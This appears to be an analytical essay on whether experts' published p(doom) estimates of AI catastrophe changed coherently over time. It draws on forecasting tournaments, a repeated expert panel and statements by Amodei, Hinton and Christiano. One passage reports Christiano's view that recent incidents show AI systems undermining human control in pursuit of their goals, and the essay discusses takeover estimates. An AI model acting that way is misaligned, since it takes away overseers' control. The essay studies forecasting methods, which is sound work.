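The experts' 12% falls within the 10% to 25% range that Amodei gave in 2023. So at least some people who knew the field held estimates of that size before the famous products appeared, and a p(doom) of 10% or 20% was newer to newspaper readers than to them. However, there were only 30 AI experts, and they may have been unusual. About 42% of the tournament's experts across all subjects had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

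Extinction and catastrophe are different events, so a trend that mixes estimates of the two can mislead. A person who compared the experts' 3% for extinction in 2022 with someone's 12% for catastrophe a year later would see a fourfold rise that never took place.

After the tournament, many participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who has since become convinced that AGI is near could therefore have more than quadrupled their estimate and still be consistent with the view they held in 2022. A rise to 10% would be harder to reconcile with that view, because someone at 0.38% should have allowed at most a 4% chance of their estimate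 ever getting that high.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds during the five-month tournament, even though they were paid for persuading others. One participant blamed the format, saying that long comment threads between strangers are a poor way to find out why somebody disagrees.

The June 2026 panel's conditional forecasts of 2% and 10% are both below the experts' 12% and use the same definition of catastrophe. But the 2026 experts were recruited separately, so the lower forecasts could reflect either a change of mind or a change of people. The tournament alone provides a baseline, and it can serve as a test only for participants who answer the same questions again.

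Hadshar also quotes Metaculus forecasts for 2100 of 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than 10% of humanity and 1.9% for extinction. Each forecast was recorded only once, so we can't tell from them whether estimates changed. According to Grace and colleagues, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, so forecasters were still moving the date earlier well after the excitement over GPT-4.

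In principle, a forecasting platform's running record suits the movement test better than a yearly survey because it contains many more revisions. But users come and go, so the crowd's estimate can change even when no user's credence does. Forecasts of human extinction also lack the usual incentive for accuracy, because nobody could collect a reward for predicting it correctly.

### Groups chosen for their concern

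People who already work on the problem give much higher figures. In February 2026, people due to attend a small summit for leaders in the field of existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

This figure is five times the AI Impacts median of 5%, but it doesn't represent an increase since 2023, because the respondents were leaders in the effort to reduce the risk, and people who think the risk is negligible seldom take that role. The question also set a deadline, which the AI Impacts wording did not, and it didn't mention AI, so a respondent could include nuclear war or an engineered plague. Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One put extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment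 much likelier, but not necessarily bad. Another said they would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The audience answered a question adapted from that survey. The words added to the question and the two years between the surveys may account for some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from selection, since the audience chose to attend an event on AI risk.

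The 11 concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration also started with a median estimate of 25%. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so the match doesn't show that worried experts' estimates were stable for three years. It could equally result from a rise in one group's estimates and a broader selection of participants in the other. The test requires repeated estimates from the same people, and these data include only one from each person.

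### The one matched panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to providing the data the test requires. In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked panel members how large an effect AI will have had on society by 2040. They answered on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, which places credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

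In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Each person assigned probabilities to the levels, which gives an expected level for each person. The mean expected level rose by 0.20 among experts, from 7.86 to 8.06, and by 0.39 among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Conservation of expected evidence applies directly here because the same people answered the same question. An expected level is an average of a person's own probabilities, so that person should expect no change in it on average. About 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% (roughly 40 people) went up by more than a point and 11% (roughly 29) went down by more than a point. If each of these 69 people had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly a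 quarter of the time.

An obvious possible cause of the average rise is that AI progressed faster than forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The panel's superforecasters also moved about twice as far as its experts, which would fit a reasonable response to news, since they had more to be surprised by. The panel's members of the public are an exception, since they moved by only 0.07.

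The panel's forecasts may still have been too low. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. More than four fifths of the predicted increase had already happened. With a third round, researchers could test whether one revision predicts the next.

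These forecasts don't measure fear of AI, since a technology at level 10 could end scarcity or end humanity. On the panel, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters think AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years will be positive. Someone might give level 10 a 10% chance in 2025 and think half of those futures catastrophic, which makes a risk of 5%. If a year later they gave level 10 a 15% chance but thought only a fifth of those futures catastrophic, their risk estimate would drop to 3% even though they expected a larger impact.

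## How few and irregular restatements limit the test

The Forecasting Research Institute could compare 264 forecasters' earlier and later answers because it had asked them all the same question twice. Nobody did that with the prominent people whose p(doom) made the news in 2023. They gave their figures in interviews and essays, and when they have given new ones, the wording, the event or the deadline has usually changed.

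| Person | When | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | AI "will go wrong" | None |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | Above 50%, or 10% to 20% | The "existential threat" | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | July 2025 | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Human extinction | About ten years |
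| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | None |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year and three years |
| Elon Musk | Unknown | About 20% | p(doom) | None |

Amodei comes closest to having answered the same question twice. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he guessed that AI would go really well but saw a 10% or 20% risk that it wouldn't. *Amodei on AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that when asked for his p(doom) two years later, he said he hated the term, then answered 25% and gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well".

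His estimate may have risen by ten points, from the middle of the first range to 25%. But he also gave a range of 10% to 25% in 2023, so it rose by zero to 15 points, depending on where in that range his credence lay. The event he was estimating may also have changed. His two percentages in 2025 add up to 100, so a disappointing but survivable future has to count as either really good or really bad, and he didn't say which.

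The test can't use Musk's figure. Axios reported it as "as high as 20%" in 2025 and around 20% in 2026, both times without a date or a definition. In July 2025, after his company released the model Grok 4, Musk said AI would most likely turn out well, which isn't a probability.

### Hinton's two figures

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Hinton as putting the risk above 50% in 2024, while news articles usually give his estimate as 10% to 20%. He gave both figures in the same answer. His own view was that the risk was above 50%, but he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He got 10% to 20% by factoring in the opinions of everybody he knew. Someone who took 50% from one page as his 2024 estimate and 10% from another as his 2026 estimate would conclude that he had become far less worried.

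Paying attention to other people's opinions is sensible, but it makes a stated figure very insensitive to the speaker's own reasoning. Suppose Hinton's own credence was 50%, the people he knew averaged 5% (the median in the AI Impacts surveys), and he settled on 15%. If w is the weight he gave his own view, then

50w + 5(1 − w) = 15

and w is about 0.22. His own credence could then have risen to 70% or dropped to 30%, and the blended figure would have been 19% or 11%. All of these fit "10% to 20%". He could have panicked or calmed down and still given the public the same range.

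Hinton's blended figure can also change when his own view doesn't. If the other people's average went from 5% to 10%, his figure would rise from 15% to about 19%, although he had learned nothing new about AI. And if those people were also taking account of Hinton's opinion, he and they would be partly repeating each other.

So a survey needs to ask for the two numbers separately. Many people probably don't know which one they're giving when a journalist asks.

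### The same number over a shorter time

In September 2026, a presenter on the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Hinton about a claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Hinton said that 10% was not unreasonable, but that nobody knew how to work out a good estimate. According to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report of the interview, he also said that he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now thought it might come in ten or less.

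If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over 40 years is about 0.26% a year, and a 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year. A person who says "10%" throughout may therefore have quadrupled their estimate of the yearly risk.

A shorter deadline can also make an estimate appear to fall when the yearly risk it implies has hardly changed. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises a July 2025 session in which Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%. That is about 1.1% a year, almost the same as 10% over ten years, even though the headline figure halved in 14 months. The comparison is loose, since catastrophic harm is a broader event than extinction.

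Christiano's two statements are even harder to compare. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows how he divided it, with 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by the smarter systems that those systems build. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) writes that he now sees a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term, and puts it at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The 15% from 2023 had no deadline and the 15% from 2026 covers three years, so the matching figures don't show that his estimate stayed the same.

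He has clearly become more worried about the next few years, but whether his total went up or down depends on what he expects after those three years. His figures imply a risk of 4% in the first year and about 6% in each of the next two. If the risk stayed at 6% a year, the total over ten years would be 44%. If the danger ended after three years, the total would be 15%, which is less than the 22% of 2023. A constant yearly risk is probably the wrong model for him, because he expects the danger to come when AI can do AI research without human help, which he thinks could be several months or several years away.

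Since 2023, deadlines have tended to get shorter, which lowers the figures. Changing the definition from extinction to any loss of control produces the opposite error by raising them. Nobody knows how far the two effects cancel.

### Round numbers and missing years

Christiano warned in 2023 that his numbers were very imprecise. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything. Those three answers have a standard deviation of about 13.5 points, so two interviewers who asked him on randomly chosen days would typically get figures about 19 points apart (13.5 × √2), even if he hadn't changed his mind. That gap is larger than the largest rise Amodei's statements allow.

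Most people also give estimates in multiples of five or ten. Suppose someone rounds to the nearest ten points and their credence rises by two. If their starting credence is equally likely to be anywhere between two multiples of ten, there is an 80% chance that the rounded figure stays the same and a 20% chance that it jumps by ten. The average change is still two points, so rounding doesn't create drift. But the squared movement averages 0.20 × 10², or 20 squared points, when the true squared movement is 4. Rounding therefore makes most people look steadier than they are and a few look much less steady. In a sample of four people, most will probably look steadier than they are.

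Long gaps between figures also hide changes in estimates. After OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, a reporter for MIT Technology Review interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts that most of them said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year. One of them, researcher Jeffrey Ladish, said "Thank God we have more time". Less than a year later, Hinton told the BBC that the time had shrunk.

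If someone's risk estimate followed these changes, it might have gone from 20% in 2023 to 12% in late 2025 and back to 20% in 2026. With all three figures, the product of the two revisions is −0.0064, a negative value that fits an overreaction followed by a correction. With only the first and last figures, the estimate appears not to have changed. Sparse figures can therefore hide a good deal of wavering, though they don't make a coherent person look incoherent.

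### Who gives a new figure, and when

Newspapers often repeat an old figure as if it were new. In September 2026, Axios introduced Hinton's 10% to 20% as "more recently", although he had given that range in 2024. Constantin (2026) repeated it in October in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, an article about an interview in which Hinton said he wasn't predicting anything specific and only meant to point to a serious risk. Hinton has also told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. If a researcher recorded each of these articles as a separate observation, Hinton's estimate would appear stable. People whose figures never move may have stopped updating, but here the figure may only be unchanged because journalists keep reusing it.

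Journalists can also leave out a new figure. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Christiano's warning that most people could die but, like Axios, omitted his figures of 4% and 15%, which come at the end of his statement. A record compiled from the news would list him as alarmed in 2026 but give no number.

People also choose when to publish their estimates, and their timing isn't random. Christiano published his new figures when he joined OpenAI's board, in an essay explaining why he thought the risk had become acute. Someone whose estimate has fallen slightly, say from 15% to 12%, has less reason to write one.

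In the earlier example, people at 20% have an 80% chance of falling to 15% and a 20% chance of rising to 40%. If a hundred of them receive separate news, about 80 fall and 20 rise, and the average stays at 20%. But if half of those who rise tell a journalist and only a tenth of those who fall do, the public hears from ten people at 40% and eight at 15%. Their average is 29%, so the group's estimate appears to have risen by nearly half even though its true average hasn't changed.

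Interviewing people on a stage or in a studio has the opposite weakness, because the easiest answer is the one they gave last time or the one the interviewer has just mentioned. Hinton gave his 10% in September 2026 in reply to someone else's estimate. Axios attributes that estimate to Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, while 凤凰网科技 attributes it to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned in protest.

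Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, and that he heard the same people express fear in private. If they always understate their worry by the same amount, changes in their stated figures still match changes in their credences. But once a few respected colleagues have publicly said 10%, others may feel free to say what they already believed. Their stated figures would then rise although their credences hadn't. This probably happened to some extent in 2023, and it may have happened again in September 2026.

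### A new method or new evidence

People can misread why an estimate changed even when they have two clear figures from one person. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum published a p(doom) of 3.38% in 2025 and raised it to 17.42% about a year later. If evidence alone had caused the increase, that evidence would have had to be six times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

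The writer explained both calculations in detail. The 2025 one began with a list of claims, such as that AI won't try to take over, at least one of which has to be true if there is to be no catastrophe. Giving each claim a probability produced an "inside view" of 37.5%, which the writer thought was far too high. They multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried too:

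0.375 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.034

By 2026 the inside view had risen to 42.22%. The writer now dropped two of the three adjustments and took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050:

0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

Applying each method to each year's inside view shows where the rise came from.

| Inside view | With the 2025 method | With the 2026 method |
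|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (2025) | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 42.2% (2026) | 3.8% | 17.4% |

The change in the inside view accounts for between 0.4 and 1.9 points of the 14-point rise. Raising the inside view from 37.5% to 42.2% requires evidence only about 1.2 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Some of the remaining rise also reflects new evidence, since the writer dropped the adjustment for unworried insiders partly because insiders had started to sound worried.

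Conservation of expected evidence averages over possible events, and a fault in the method isn't one of them. The fault was already there when the writer published the first figure, and anyone could have found it that day. In 2025, one reader noticed that the writer's three adjustments largely determined the result, and guessed that the writer might have chosen different ones if the inside view had come out differently. The writer also called the adjustments Bayes factors, which multiply the odds, but applied them to the probability. Applied correctly, the same three factors turn 37.5% into 5.1%.

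The rise to 17.42% is therefore good evidence that the writer came to think 3.38% was too low, but it doesn't show much about how alarming the intervening year was. The new figure is also much less precise than it looks. The writer calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary, and a weight of 50% would have given 21.6%, while 70% would have given 13.3%.

Nathan Young, writing on the same forum, instead lowered his estimate from 5% to about 1%. He describes both figures as vibes and says he wrote the essay in about half an hour, but most of his reasons concern actual developments. People's expected dates for human-level AI seemed to be getting later. Revenue was spreading across many AI companies, so no single one seemed likely to outgrow the power of governments. The public was coming to dislike AI, which made regulation more likely. He also listed reasons for more worry, such as rivalry between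 the United States and China. A reader asked how these considerations added up to a fall from 5% to 1%, and the essay contains no calculation showing this.

Young's figures are rougher than the other writer's, but his change is closer to the kind that the theorem covers. It also lets other people work out how his estimate should change next. If later dates made him less worried, the rapid progress of 2026 should have made him more worried, unless his other reasons had become stronger.

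A fall like his is also much less remarkable than a rise of the same proportion. By the 1/x bound, someone whose estimate is 1% should allow at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 5%, but someone at 5% can allow up to a 96% chance of falling to 1%, because their credence in survival only has to rise from 95% to 99%.

### Twenty people and one piece of news

Adding more people can only partly make up for how unreliable each person's figures are, because the same events shift many people's estimates at once.

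Suppose n people each revise their estimate once. Each revision has a variance of σ², and any two people's revisions have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the revisions contains n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average revision = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

The average of m independent revisions would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people the n correlated ones are worth:

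m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 20 people and a correlation of 0.8, this is 20 ÷ 16.2, or about 1.2.

| Correlation between people's revisions | Worth of 5 people | Worth of 20 people | Worth of 1,000 people | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

m can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, however many people take part. In the earlier worked example, the evidence from one person whose figure had stayed at 20% favoured a fitting response over overreaction by 1.65 to 1. Twenty such people with a correlation (ρ) of 0.8 would raise that only to 1.85 to 1.

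Nobody has measured the correlation for AI risk estimates. A value of 0.8 would mean that shared news accounts for four fifths of the variance in each person's revisions, which seems plausible for people who know each other and use the same models. In the week Coxon resigned in September 2026, Hubinger backed him, Hinton called Hubinger's figure reasonable and Christiano published his own warning. Hinton was commenting on a number put to him, and Christiano had his own arguments but was partly reacting to incidents that everyone in the field had heard about. Semafor nevertheless presented them as two pioneers supporting one researcher's claim.

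The correlation must be lower in a more varied group, because people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Christiano took the recent incidents as evidence that AI systems do undermine human control in pursuit of their goals. The forum writer whose estimate rose to 17.42% found them encouraging in one respect, because the danger was appearing gradually and people were responding. If such differences brought the correlation down to 0.2, twenty people would provide about as much evidence as four independent people.

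Adding rounds strengthens the test much more than adding people. A coherent person's successive revisions are uncorrelated, so each round adds new information even if the same news moves everyone's estimates. If different people's revisions in the same round have a correlation of 0.8, twenty people who revise ten times provide about as much information as 12 independent revisions, whereas a thousand people who revise once provide only about as much as 1.2.

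### A record that could support the test

A usable record needs one unchanging question that defines the event as precisely as the Forecasting Research Institute does and sets a calendar date as the deadline, rather than "the next ten years". People should answer to the nearest percentage point, or in odds if they think the risk is tiny. They should give their own estimate first, then a second one that takes account of what others think.

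Researchers should also fix the survey dates in advance and ask everyone, whether or not anything has happened. That way they record small declines, such as from 15% to 12%, as well as the estimates of people who have just resigned in alarm. The same people have to answer each time. If the least worried drop out, the average will rise even if nobody's estimate changes, so researchers need to follow up with those who leave, or at least compare them with those who stay.

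Asking the question again two weeks later would show how much of the movement in estimates is noise. If little has happened in between, the variance of the noise is half the average squared difference between the two answers. For someone as changeable as Christiano said he was in 2023, that variance would be about 180 squared percentage points, and the researcher would know not to treat a move from 46% to 35% as a real change of view.

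People who change their estimate should say why, and those who have changed their method should also apply the new one to their old information. In the forum writer's case, doing so gives 15.5%, from which the researcher can work out how much of the rise was unrelated to the year's events.

Conditional forecasts would reduce the problem of common shocks. Suppose shared news causes 80% of the variance in people's revisions, and their recorded conditional forecasts account for three quarters of that shared variance. Subtracting the predicted changes leaves a shared variance of 20% of the original, alongside the 20% that is personal. For twenty people, the variance of the average unexplained revision falls from 81% of a single person's original variance to 21%. Adding respondents alone could not reduce it below 80%.
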